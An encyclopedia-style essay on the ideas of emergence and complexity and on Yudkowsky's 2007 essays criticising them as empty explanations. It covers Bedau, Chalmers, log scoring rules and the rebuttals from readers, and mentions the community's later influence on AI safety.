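# Rationalist critiques of emergence and complexity as explanations, and their influence on AI safety

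## What emergence, complexity and complexity science mean

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have. Complexity science, the study of systems of many interacting and often adaptive parts, relies heavily on the idea. In August 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in blog essays that "emergence" and "complexity" explain nothing when offered as explanations. The essays became core reading in a community from which much of AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) later grew, and people there still disagree about whether the field lost something by accepting their argument. Both words have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a speaker intends.

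### Emergence: the case of water

Water is liquid at room temperature, but liquidity is a property of a large set of molecules and makes no sense for a single one (*Explaining Emergence*, 2023). It is also not obvious from hydrogen and oxygen, which are both gases under the same conditions. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that no experiments on hydrogen and oxygen separately, and no knowledge of their laws, would let anyone deduce that the two together produce water. G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1875 for effects of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* contrasts them, as Lewes did, with "resultant" ones such as an object's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts.

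Physics can now explain Mill's example. The hydrogen atoms of one water molecule attract the oxygen atom of the next, and at room temperature the attraction is strong enough to keep the molecules close together but too weak to lock them in place. A blog post on the philosophy of science, *Reduction and surprisal, or, why water is wet* (2011), treats the change since Mill's day as a change in how surprised people ought to be. In information theory, an outcome to which someone gives probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. A chemist who knows only that the ingredients are gases might give a liquid one chance in a thousand, so a glass of water would have a surprisal of about 10 bits. A chemist who can compute how the molecules bond might give it 99 per cent, so the same glass would have a surprisal of about 0.01 bits.

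*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) holds that a claim of emergence requires at least compression, meaning a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of each particle, while fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Even someone who could track every molecule would seldom want to. Physicists call the step from the long description to the short one coarse-graining, and it matters which details are discarded. An astronomer can predict a planet's path from the motion of its centre of mass and ignore nearly everything else about it, but *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) points out that discarding an arbitrary part of the microscopic data would make prediction impossible.

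### Weak and strong emergence

The bare definition is too broad. As the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) observed in *Varieties of Emergence*, filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts have, and nobody finds them puzzling. *Strong and weak emergence* (Chalmers, 2006) distinguishes two narrower ideas. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that level. It is weakly emergent when truths about it are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

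Strong emergence, if it exists, means that physics is incomplete and that there must be extra fundamental laws connecting the levels of nature. Weak emergence supports physicalism, because it shows how simple laws can produce results that look novel and irreducible. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a reasoner with unlimited powers who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could work out the rest, including chemistry, biology and economics.

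The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, asks whether "truths about the lower level" include the relations between the parts or only facts about each part taken singly. If the relations are left out, the pressure of a gas is already emergent, which is no problem for reductionism. If they are included, a property that still could not be deduced would show that reductionism is false as a universal claim. Shalizi does not see how anyone could establish such a case, since failing to find a deduction does not prove that none exists.

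In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau gave a more exact test for weak emergence. It applies to a system of small parts in which a rule determines the parts' next state from their present state. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, *but only by simulation*. Compound interest fails the test because a formula gives the balance after fifty years without working through the first forty-nine. A weakly emergent property has no such shortcut, so learning the state at step 1,000 requires computing the 999 steps before it.

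Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. From this rule come patterns that never change, patterns that oscillate, and the glider, a group of five cells that goes through a cycle of four shapes and ends each cycle one cell further along the diagonal. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, behaves far less tidily. It churns, grows irregularly, and throws off debris and gliders. Does it grow for ever? Bedau knew of no way to answer except to run it. (It does not. Its population stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

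Chalmers's and Bedau's tests do not always agree. Chalmers uses the glider as an example of weak emergence, since nobody would expect it from the rule. But anyone who has worked through four steps can easily predict where a lone glider will be after four million, so its path does not seem to pass Bedau's test. Unexpectedness also depends on the observer, and in early notes attached to the 2002 text Chalmers described emergence as a psychological property. Bedau wanted a test that depends on what derivations exist, regardless of what anyone knows. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the system to derive a weakly emergent fact, though it would finish sooner. Liquid water meets Bedau's standard only if no derivation shorter than a simulation exists.

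In both cases, the parts and their interactions produce the whole, however hard the derivation may be. Scientists almost always mean this weak kind of emergence when they use the word, according to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences, gives a similar impression of physicists, though not one based on a poll, and names two dissenters, Ellis and Drossel, who find strong emergence in condensed matter physics. Bedau thought strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", at least in the version where the whole has an irreducible influence on its parts. He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about twenty-five years old, which suggests that the research programme was not thriving.

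One can reject strong emergence and still deny that the fundamental laws are enough to do science with. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that scientists could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that each level of size and complexity shows new properties, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other, so biology is not just applied chemistry. For example, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it.

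### Three senses of "complexity"

In everyday speech, something is complex if it has many parts and is hard to follow. A tax code and an airliner are both complex in this sense. The judgement depends partly on who makes it, since an accountant may find the tax code manageable.

Mathematicians have a definition of complexity that does not depend on who is observing. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print *x* and stop. Changing the computer changes *K* by no more than a constant, whatever the pattern. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a very high one, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

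A pattern that is complex in the everyday sense can be simple in the mathematical sense. The R pentomino after 1,000 steps is a sprawl of blocks, blinkers and gliders that anyone would call complex. Its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because a program can generate it from only the rule, the five starting cells and the number 1,000. The coin tosses are as complex as a pattern can be on this measure, but they interest nobody. In his early notes, Chalmers considered using the measure to make "complexity" precise in a definition of emergence, but suspected that the result would be a little simplistic.

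The third sense refers to a subject matter. Complexity scientists study ant colonies, brains, economies, ecosystems and the internet. By "complex" they roughly mean that a system has many interacting parts, which often adapt to one another, and that the interactions matter to what the whole does. A system can be complex in this sense even if it has a short description.

### What complexity scientists do

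Much of complexity science consists of applying a few families of models to different subjects. A network model reduces a system to nodes and the links between them, and shows how the pattern of links affects the spread of, for example, a disease or a power failure. Albert-László Barabási, a physicist by training, became known for his studies of real networks such as the internet.

Dynamical systems theory studies the rules by which a system's state changes over time. Its best-known discovery is chaos. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points separate exponentially. An initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λ*t*), where λ is a positive constant that depends on the system, until the error is as large as the range of possible states. After that, a forecast of the exact state is useless, even if the rule is known perfectly and involves no chance.

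Statistical physics contributes tools for studying systems with very large numbers of parts, most importantly the theory of phase transitions. A researcher varies one quantity, such as temperature, and measures another that summarises the system's order, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron. The order appears or vanishes near a critical value of the first quantity, although nothing about the individual atoms has changed.

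In an agent-based model, the researcher writes rules for many agents, lets them interact in a computer simulation and observes their collective behaviour. In a standard example, each simulated bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Together the birds form a flock that steers around obstacles, though none of the rules is about flocks. This is derivation by simulation, much as Bedau describes it. He acknowledged that such a derivation can contain so much accidental detail that nobody can grasp it as a whole or see why it came out as it did.

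The best-known home of this work is the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico that opened in 1984. In 1997 Bedau described it as the site of much of the recent activity in the "sciences of complexity". In a magazine column (American Institute of Physics, 1991), Anderson wrote that he had come to see *More Is Different* as an early manifesto for a turn in physics towards studying how complexity arises from simplicity.

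Practitioners disagree about what unifies the field. David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, defines it by the things it studies. In a podcast interview he called complexity "the study of teleonomic matter", meaning matter that behaves as though it had purposes. On this view, microbes, brains and societies all carry some encoding of the world they live in. A hurricane does not, so Krakauer does not count it as a complex system. This definition is narrower than many people would expect, given that a tornado is the first example of apparent emergence in Bedau's paper. Other researchers think that self-encoding is a side issue. They see the field as a physicist's way of thinking applied to markets, cities and other subjects usually considered outside physics.

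### The rationalists

Yudkowsky never attended college and describes himself as a decision theorist, according to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview by the science journalist John Horgan. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later worked on the safety of machines more intelligent than people. He told Horgan that good outcomes from such machines are possible but will not come by default.

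He began posting in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of human judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Over the next three years he wrote several hundred essays there on probability, evidence, explanation, physics, the mind and AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences, and they include the 2007 essays on emergence and complexity. In 2009 he moved to a new community site, LessWrong, where the essays became the founding texts. The people and institutions that gathered around the two blogs are known as the rationalist community, or the rationalists, a name that has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Its members care about calibrated belief, and their model of good reasoning is Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Yudkowsky told Horgan that what he valued most in the theorem was simply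 that there are laws governing whether a way of thinking yields an accurate picture of the world.

AI safety grew out of this circle partly because Yudkowsky meant it to. He hoped that people who learned to reason carefully would see the danger from advanced AI and help address it, and a number of them did. MIRI recruited from his readers, and its researchers developed agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories of idealised agents. Agent foundations is one branch of alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, where researchers from MIRI, universities and AI companies post technical work and criticise one another's. Other people entered the field through academic machine learning or philosophy, some without having read any of the Sequences, but for many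 years much of the argument about alignment took place on LessWrong and its offshoots.

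## The 2007 argument that "emergence" and "complexity" explain nothing

Yudkowsky made his case against "emergence" and "complexity" in four short essays on Overcoming Bias in August 2007. *Semantic Stopsigns* (24 August) and *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (25 August) describe the general mistake of accepting a word as an answer when it explains nothing. *The Futility of Emergence* (26 August) and *Say Not "Complexity"* (29 August) argue that educated people, including AI researchers, make the same mistake with scientific vocabulary.

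### Answers that stop inquiry

Yudkowsky's *Semantic Stopsigns* opens with a dialogue in which a child asks where a rock came from. The rock came off a boulder, the boulder rolled down a mountain, the mountain is the bones of the giant Ymir, and Ymir came from the great abyss. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the reply is never to ask that question. Yudkowsky credits the essay's title term to Jonathan Wallace, who had suggested that "God!", offered as the reason anything exists, works like a traffic sign to stop thinking. Anyone who asks what caused the universe can also ask what caused God, and replying that God has no cause is no better than replying that time began with the Big Bang.

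Secular words can work the same way. An acquaintance of Yudkowsky's answered every hard question about regulating new technologies with "Liberal democracy!" and would not consider how well democracies had handled equally hard problems before. Yudkowsky thought that if someone had proposed giving the job to Coca-Cola, he would have immediately asked why anyone should trust the company.

Yudkowsky called a word a semantic stopsign for someone who uses it and fails to consider the obvious next question. "Intelligence" had once been one for him. He warned readers not to turn "semantic stopsign" into an all-purpose rebuttal, because no word is a stopsign in itself. By his definition, a physicist who calls superconductivity emergent and then works out how it happens has done nothing wrong. The community wiki's definition is less careful. *Semantic Stopsign*, by Nesov and PeerInfinity, defines the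 term as "a meaningless, generic explanation that creates the illusion of giving an answer", which moves the fault from the person to the explanation.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is vitalism, the theory that living things move and grow because of a vital force, or élan vital, which dead matter lacks. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Someone who is told that élan vital moves a hand still cannot say whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it, unless he has already checked. A vitalist could have given the same explanation in either case. Yudkowsky thinks vitalism deserves the same mockery as the would-be doctor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people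 to sleep.

*Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* ends with four signs of an answer of this type:

1. It ends people's curiosity without changing what they expect to observe.
2. It has no moving parts. It consists of a force or substance, with no account of why the force or substance behaves as it does.
3. The people who offer it are proud of their ignorance and speak of the phenomenon as beyond ordinary science.
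4. The phenomenon is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

The most important of these signs is that the answer doesn't change anyone's expectations. Pride in ignorance is a fact about a theory's defenders, and the theory could still be sound. A lack of moving parts is not always a fault either, since physicists know of no mechanism underneath the electromagnetic field. Yudkowsky's answer to that case was that exact mathematical rules govern the field, so anyone who knows the rules can calculate what it will do, which nobody can do with élan vital.

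By that standard, vitalism was not quite as empty as Yudkowsky made out. He mentioned that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler seriously undermined it by making urea, a component of urine, from ordinary chemicals. A reader pointed out that no evidence could count against a theory that fits every possible outcome. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that every theory of this kind does rule out one thing, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. His other example, phlogiston, was not quite empty either. Chemists supposed that burning things release this substance. Yudkowsky complained that they looked at the result of a reaction first and fitted phlogiston to it afterwards, but the theory did suggest that things should lose weight when they burn, whereas metals gain weight.

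This weakens the comparison between emergence and vitalism. Neuroscientists could discover the mechanism behind intelligence without contradicting the claim that intelligence is emergent, because any mechanism built out of neurons would fit that claim. The claim therefore rules out even less than vitalism did. It is also less harmful, since it does not imply that the search for a mechanism must fail.

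### The case against "emergence"

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the premise that an explanation must change what someone expects to observe. A person who learns why bread rises should be better at guessing what will happen if the baker leaves out the yeast. If someone with a supposed explanation expects exactly the same things in every situation as someone without it, the first person has learned nothing about the world from it.

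He then applies the requirement to the sentence "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon". A listener who already thinks that brains produce intelligence learns nothing from it about how quickly people learn, which problems they find hard or what a given brain injury will do to them. Part of the problem is that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements, covers everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore explains it about as well as saying that it is not a quark.

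The argument also needs a claim about psychology, because an empty remark does little harm unless people take it for an answer. Yudkowsky held that people find the word "emergence" satisfying, and he called emergence "the junk food of curiosity". He considered the word worse than an admission of ignorance, because someone who thinks emergence is how neurons produce intelligence has much less reason to keep looking than someone who says "I don't know".

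Yudkowsky gave little evidence that people really talk this way. He wrote that he had lost track of how often he had heard intelligence explained as emergent, but he named no one. The computer designer Hillis (1988) provides some earlier support. He observed that emergence lets people believe in physical causes while maintaining that no reductionist explanation of thought is possible. For those who fear a mechanical account of the mind, he wrote, ignorance of how the parts produce the whole offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". This resembles the pride in ignorance on Yudkowsky's list, and Hillis worked in AI and took emergence seriously. He went on to describe a revival of interest in emergent behaviour among people building models of it, including simulated neural networks and cellular automata.

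Yudkowsky did not object to work of that kind. He accepted the verb in "X emerges from Y", provided that Y is a specific model with parts that someone can examine, but he objected to the noun "emergence". "Arises from" can be used in the same way as "emerges from". Gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, as described by the equations of general relativity, and chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, as detailed by quantum electrodynamics. In both examples the verb only introduces a theory, which readers can judge on its merits. Nobody would accept "arisence" as an explanation of gravity, and Yudkowsky thought "emergence" should be rejected as an explanation for the same reason.

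He offered two quick tests. The first is to delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and he could see no loss. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical". He argued that "Human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing" conveys just as much about how intelligent beings behave. He also tried the deletion on a sentence about ants and then wrote a better one: researchers can predict some of what a colony does from models that contain only individual ants, with no variable for the colony as a whole. This version specifies what the model contains and what it can be used for. It would be false if nobody could predict anything about colonies without a colony-level variable.

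Deletion is a rough test. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that "quicksort is a recursive algorithm" also survives the loss of its adjective, although "recursive" tells a programmer something useful about the algorithm. The best answer on Yudkowsky's behalf is that many algorithms are not recursive, whereas almost everything is emergent on the definition he quoted. When readers gave him examples of emergent things, he asked for examples of things that are *not* emergent. He also thought that a clear boundary would not be enough. The set of left-handed, red-haired Canadian women has a clear boundary, but learning that a woman belongs to it probably tells you nothing interesting beyond the definition. He wanted to know what anyone could infer from something being emergent. Readers proposed several answers at the time and were still proposing new ones in 2025, when *Emergence Spirals*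 appeared.

The philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had made part of this argument in 1948. They argued that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, when the theory does not allow anyone to derive the property from given facts about the parts. The liquidity of water was emergent in this sense for Mill but is not for a modern chemist. Calling life or mind emergent then means roughly that nobody can yet explain it from its parts. Hempel and Oppenheim compared the stronger doctrine, that some properties can never be predicted, to vitalism, and complained that it discourages research.

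Yudkowsky reached a similar view through psychology. He wrote that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so no phenomenon is mysterious in itself. But Hempel and Oppenheim still accepted "emergence" as a way to report what science could not explain at a given time. Yudkowsky objected that people who hear such a report mistake it for the missing explanation.

### Marcello and the Rubik's Cube

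*Say Not "Complexity"* recounts a conversation between Yudkowsky and Marcello, a recent acquaintance who had competed at the national level in mathematical and computing olympiads. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Marcello could learn to think about AI, so he asked him how an AI might discover for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. It is trivial to program in a known solution, but difficult to explain how a machine could work out the laws of the cube and invent the idea of a "macro", a sequence of moves that it can reuse as a single step.

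Marcello said that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity", because it should never be a goal in itself and only makes things harder when it is. He was thinking of all the people he had heard predict that the internet would "wake up" as an AI once it became complex enough. Marcello objected that there had to be *some* amount of complexity that would be enough.

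Marcello's reply is hard to deny but unhelpful. Any program that can work out the cube has a certain size and number of parts, but so do an enormous number of programs that can't, so a programmer who knew the right size exactly would still not know what to write.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Marcello had read *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky's long essay about probability. Marcello had, and Yudkowsky told him that saying "complexity" "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". Marcello immediately saw the likeness to "emergence" and said he would now have to think about how the thing might actually happen. Yudkowsky thought Marcello might be teachable, and the two later worked together on AI theory for a year.

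According to Yudkowsky, the mistake happens faster than a person can put it into words. He reaches something he does not understand, assigns it a cause that feels like an explanation, and moves on without noticing that he still does not understand it. Banning the word "complexity" would not cure the habit, because many other words can serve the same purpose. People have to learn to notice what they still do not understand.

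To help with this, Yudkowsky and Marcello made it a rule to say "magic", as in "X magically does Y", whenever they came to something they did not understand, which was often. Yudkowsky had used the same word to ridicule talk of emergence in a post published three days before this one. The two uses are consistent, because a researcher who writes "magic" in a design knows that a step is missing and that he will have to come back to it, while one who writes "complexity" may believe that he has finished.

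Yudkowsky suspected that professional incentives make matters worse. An academic paper that includes some "emergent phenomena" looks complete, but a journal might reject the same paper if it admitted that nobody knew how one part worked. An AI company founder who made the equivalent admission would have to give up his plans. Yudkowsky gave no examples to support his suspicion about journals, but he soon made the same complaint about whole approaches to building AI.

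### What it means to concentrate probability

In the phrase that persuaded Marcello, to concentrate probability mass means to put most of one's belief in a few outcomes before seeing what happens. Probability mass is a person's total belief, which must add up to one. Yudkowsky compares it to a lump of clay that someone has to divide among the possible outcomes. More clay on one outcome leaves less for the others, so nobody can honestly expect every outcome.

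Yudkowsky wanted a scoring rule under which people do best by stating the probabilities they really believe. The obvious rule, which pays people whatever they bet on the outcome that occurs, does not achieve this. Suppose a light flashes red 60 per cent of the time, and blue and green 20 per cent each. A player divides one dollar among the colours and receives whatever she put on the colour that comes up. If she divides it according to the true frequencies, she wins 44 cents a round on average. If she puts the whole dollar on red, she averages 60 cents, so the rule rewards her for pretending to be certain.

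He also wanted the total to be the same however the players count their predictions. Suppose a player gives green a 60 per cent chance on the first flash and then, after seeing green, gives blue 25 per cent on the second. Her probability for the whole sequence is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent. It should not matter whether the referee scores two predictions and adds up the results or scores the sequence once. Probabilities multiply and scores add, and the logarithm is the function that turns multiplication into addition. So the score for giving probability *p* to the outcome that happens is

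score = log₂ *p*.

This score is the surprisal of an outcome with its sign reversed. The best possible score is zero, for someone who was certain and correct, and scores become more negative as the truth becomes more surprising. Statisticians often minimize the surprisal itself, as a penalty called "log loss". *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) includes log loss alongside squared error, which also rewards honesty but does not add up across predictions in the way Yudkowsky required.

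In an example with ten possible outcomes, a vague hypothesis gives each a probability of 0.1. A specific one gives 0.7 to a single outcome and splits the other 0.3 evenly among the remaining nine, about 0.033 each.

| What happens | Vague hypothesis | Specific hypothesis | Gain or loss from being specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured outcome | log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 | log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 | +2.81 bits |
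| Any other outcome | log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 | log₂ 0.033 = −4.91 | −1.58 bits |

A gain of 2.81 bits multiplies the odds in favour of the specific hypothesis by seven, and a loss of 1.58 bits divides them by three. The specific hypothesis gains on average if its favoured outcome happens more than about 36 per cent of the time. If that outcome happens in seven trials out of ten, the hypothesis gains about 14.9 bits over the ten trials, enough to turn even odds into odds of roughly 30,000 to one. Someone who held the vague hypothesis throughout was never badly wrong, but did only as well as someone who knew nothing about the subject.

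Even if "emergence" implies that the parts produce the behaviour by *some* mechanism, knowing this does not improve a first prediction without a reason to favour one mechanism over another. In the same example, suppose there are ten specific hypotheses, each giving a different outcome a probability of 0.7, and someone knows that one of them is correct but has no idea which. Her probability for any particular outcome is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033, or about 0.1, the same as under the vague hypothesis. Marcello was in this position when he insisted that some amount of complexity would do it.

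Yudkowsky's claim that "emergence" fits every outcome equally well is a judgement, not a measurement taken from the example, because people who say that intelligence is emergent do not attach probabilities to a list of outcomes. He admitted that some verbal hypotheses are so vague that only a superhuman intelligence could calculate how vague they are. The mathematics still makes clear what the judgement means.

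Most vague hypotheses are better than nothing. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives 90 per cent probability to 51, and a vague theory gives 90 per cent to the fifties as a group, or 9 per cent to each number. If the answer is 51, the evidence favours the precise theory over the vague one by ten to one. It also favours the vague theory by nine to one over complete ignorance, which gives each number 1 per cent. An imprecise claim can therefore still explain something, and the critique succeeds only if "intelligence is emergent" rules out nothing, or nothing that the listener had not already ruled out.

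### What the critique leaves standing

Yudkowsky thought a theory could deserve belief without being mathematical. He called his own standard for a "technical" theory too strict, and cited Darwin's theory as evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the Sun, if powered by gravity, could have burned for at most about 40 million years, but evolution seemed to need hundreds of millions. The evolutionists lacked the physicists' equations and precise numbers. They also did not know about DNA, and much of what their theory explained was already familiar. Kelvin, who had declared life beyond the reach of science, thought the calculation was enough to disprove natural selection.

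The evolutionists were right. The Sun runs on nuclear reactions, which nobody knew about then. Yudkowsky called theories like early Darwinism "semitechnical". They make loose predictions that are right more often than chance, and over many cases the small gains add up to a large advantage over ignorance. He wrote that telling a good semitechnical theory from nonsense takes skill and cannot be done with a checklist. He also warned that people who apply stricter standards to theories they dislike make themselves more stupid. He did not go so far as to dismiss a whole field because its theories are verbal.

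Yudkowsky also accepted models that ignore the lowest level. Engineers can predict how a Boeing 747 will fly with a computer model that contains no atoms, and this is not a fault in the model. Simulating every particle would take far too much computing power. He imagined an aerodynamic model that violates conservation of momentum slightly but gives better predictions for the same computing time. Engineers would be right to use it, though the aeroplane itself would still conserve momentum. On this view, atomic theory supports the approximate model, because someone who thinks through what atoms do can see why the approximation ought to work. Many scientists mean this kind of coarse-graining when they speak of emergence, and Yudkowsky did not object to it. He insisted only that the levels are in the description. For example, physicists describe liquids without supposing a fundamental property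 of liquidity.

Yudkowsky was less critical of "complexity" than of "emergence". He said that complexity is not a useless concept and pointed to its mathematical versions, including Kolmogorov complexity and Vapnik-Chervonenkis complexity. The latter measures how flexible a family of hypotheses is. For example, suppose each point on a sheet of paper is coloured black or white, and the task is to separate the colours with a straight line. This is always possible with three points that do not lie in a row, however they are coloured. With four points, wherever they are, at least one colouring cannot be separated by any straight line. The measure for straight lines on a flat sheet is therefore three. If a family can fit every possible colouring of a set of points, then its fit to the actual colouring is uninformative. Yudkowsky made much the same point about emergence.

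Complexity also matters in everyday judgement, such as when people decide whether a hypothesis is too complicated for the evidence or whether a design has unnecessary parts. In these cases, people estimate complexity to draw a conclusion. Marcello had instead offered it as the cause of a machine's success. Yudkowsky objected to this use, in which the word replaces an explanation of how the machine works.

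The difference explains how he could tell Marcello not to say "complexity" and also maintain, in other essays, that human values are complex. He meant that no short rule captures what people care about, and that a future governed by goals without the details of human morality would contain almost nothing worth having. This is a claim about a property, and it can change what someone expects. Suppose a philosopher who likes elegance is considering ten descriptions of human values. She gives the two short, elegant ones a probability of 0.4 each and the other eight 0.025 each. If she becomes convinced that values are too complex for either short description, her probability for each of the others rises to 0.125. If one of those eight is correct, she has multiplied its probability by five and gained about 2.3 bits. She still needs to know more about people to find out which of the eight it is.

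## The argument that emergence names something real

Many readers disagreed with *The Futility of Emergence* in the comments, and people new to the essays were still adding objections years later. They argued that the word "emergence" conveys something true and useful about a system, though hardly any of them defended it as an explanation. Several said they had never heard anyone use the word the way Yudkowsky described.

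### Systems with nobody in charge

According to an early comment, emergent behaviour comes from the interaction of many parts, while other behaviour comes from a central controller or a designer. Calling something emergent therefore tells people what kind of explanation to look for. Another reader gave the example of a bee colony, whose activity comes from all the bees together and not from the queen's control, as people once thought. Similarly, prices in a free market come from a huge number of separate transactions, whereas officials set them in a planned economy. The idea also offers some protection against conspiracy theories, because someone who understands it will not assume that an orderly society needs a commander. People may keep order by shunning those who break the rules.

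A commenter called Jadagul applied the idea to traffic. Some jams have a simple explanation, such as a ten-car pile-up a mile ahead that has closed five of six lanes, and Jadagul would not call these emergent. Other jams form in rush hour without a crash. They result from the small decisions of many drivers, and removing any one decision would not prevent the jam. The lack of a single cause frustrates people who want to know why a ten-mile drive takes two hours, and it frustrates the people trying to fix the problem even more.

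A later reader recalled research, without giving a source, in which a single car that braked for too long could jam a full motorway. The driver behind brakes for slightly longer, the next driver for longer still, and eventually the cars stop. The reader concluded that these jams do have a cause, and that calling them emergent discourages people from looking for it. But if any driver's hesitation can start a jam on a crowded road, stopping one driver from braking won't prevent jams, because another driver can start one. Jadagul's distinction therefore survives, and it rightly implies that looking for a culprit is a waste of time. But we need to understand the braking mechanism to see what might work instead, such as larger gaps between cars.

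These examples counter Yudkowsky's comparison of "It's an emergent phenomenon" to "It's not a quark". A beekeeper who believes that the queen gives the orders will expect foraging to stop the moment she dies, and will change that prediction after learning that she doesn't give them. One reader compared "emergent" to "naturalism" for this reason. Both words could give new predictions to somebody who had believed in a designer, though not to Yudkowsky or that reader.

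The gain depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a system has a central controller and a 40 per cent chance that it has none. If she learns that there is none, the probability of every decentralised mechanism she was considering rises by a factor of 2.5, and if one of them is correct she has gained about 1.3 bits. A listener who was already 99 per cent sure that there was no controller gains about 0.01 bits. Yudkowsky was writing for people who already believed that brains produce intelligence without a soul, so they learned very little from the word.

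The word "emergent" is still useful for answering people who assume that a whole can have only the properties of its parts. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. One commenter imagined a programmer who plans to build a machine that understands Chinese out of NAND gates, which are very simple logic circuits. A philosopher objects that no NAND gate understands Chinese even a little, so no collection of them can. The programmer answers that the understanding will be an emergent property of the whole system, and then offers to explain the code. That answer rejects the philosopher's assumption, but the programmer still needs the code to show how this system would understand Chinese.

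### Describing and explaining

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the word "emergent", which they used to describe a phenomenon or mark out a subject for research, never to explain anything. One called the use of "emergence" as an explanation a category mistake, and thought this undermined the comparison with vitalism, because vitalists did offer their vital force as an explanation, though a bad one. "Emergent" is a description that some people misuse, much as some people say "quantum mechanics" when they mean magic, but that is no reason for physicists to give up quantum mechanics.

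Another reader compared using the word to the way programmers may name a function first and write its code later. The reply was that people often write the name and then announce that the program is finished. Both can be right, since they are describing different people. The reader who called "Quarks are emergent" an anti-explanation described the honest use well, as a way to mark where an explanation should go without giving one. Yudkowsky and Marcello used "magic" for much the same purpose, but "emergent" is a poorer marker because it sounds like an explanation.

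### "Tell me what it isn't!"

Yudkowsky had argued in several essays that the strength of an idea lies in what it rules out. He was discouraged when readers kept sending him examples of emergence, and wrote, "Tell me what it isn't!"

Several people tried to distinguish what is emergent from what isn't. One reader said that a large equilateral triangle made of smaller ones has no emergent properties. A commenter called Zubon used the online game *Asheron's Call* as an example. Zubon did not count players growing stronger by killing monsters as emergent, because the designers wrote the rules for that purpose, but did count some players' discovery that they could make rabbits stronger by letting the rabbits kill them. Another commenter, HI, would call liquid water emergent, but not a hydrogen atom or a single water molecule, because they have too few parts.

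These answers do exclude some things from the category, but by different criteria. Zubon's depends on what a designer intended, and HI's on the number of parts. Even readers who thought they agreed could mean different things. A commenter, BJK, said that the alternative to an emergent market crash was a random one, with prices moving like the molecules of a gas. Someone else saw merit in BJK's point but gave special conditions, such as rising interest rates and too much borrowing, as the alternative.

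Yudkowsky asked whether it was a little suspicious that so many people found the concept useful but defined it differently. Others replied that people also disagree about what "cause" and "intelligence" mean. People disagree about "bias" too, a word in the name of the blog where they were writing. This is a fair answer, since a concept can be useful before anyone has defined it well, but a listener still has to guess which meaning a speaker has in mind.

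He then set a harder challenge, asking whether anyone could *force* him to talk about emergence, or about a concept with the same structure under another name. An example from the board game Go shows how hard this is. A connected group of stones that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe from capture, because the opponent cannot fill both spaces in one move. This follows from the rules about single stones and is not a separate rule. A serious player has to learn about eyes, but can become a master without ever using the word "emergent".

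One reader raised an objection that was harder to resist: Yudkowsky's own improved sentence about ants and colonies expressed just what people mean when they say that intelligence emerges from neurons. If so, Yudkowsky needed the concept and had only spelled it out. He could still prefer the longer version, because nobody would mistake it for an explanation of the ants' behavior.

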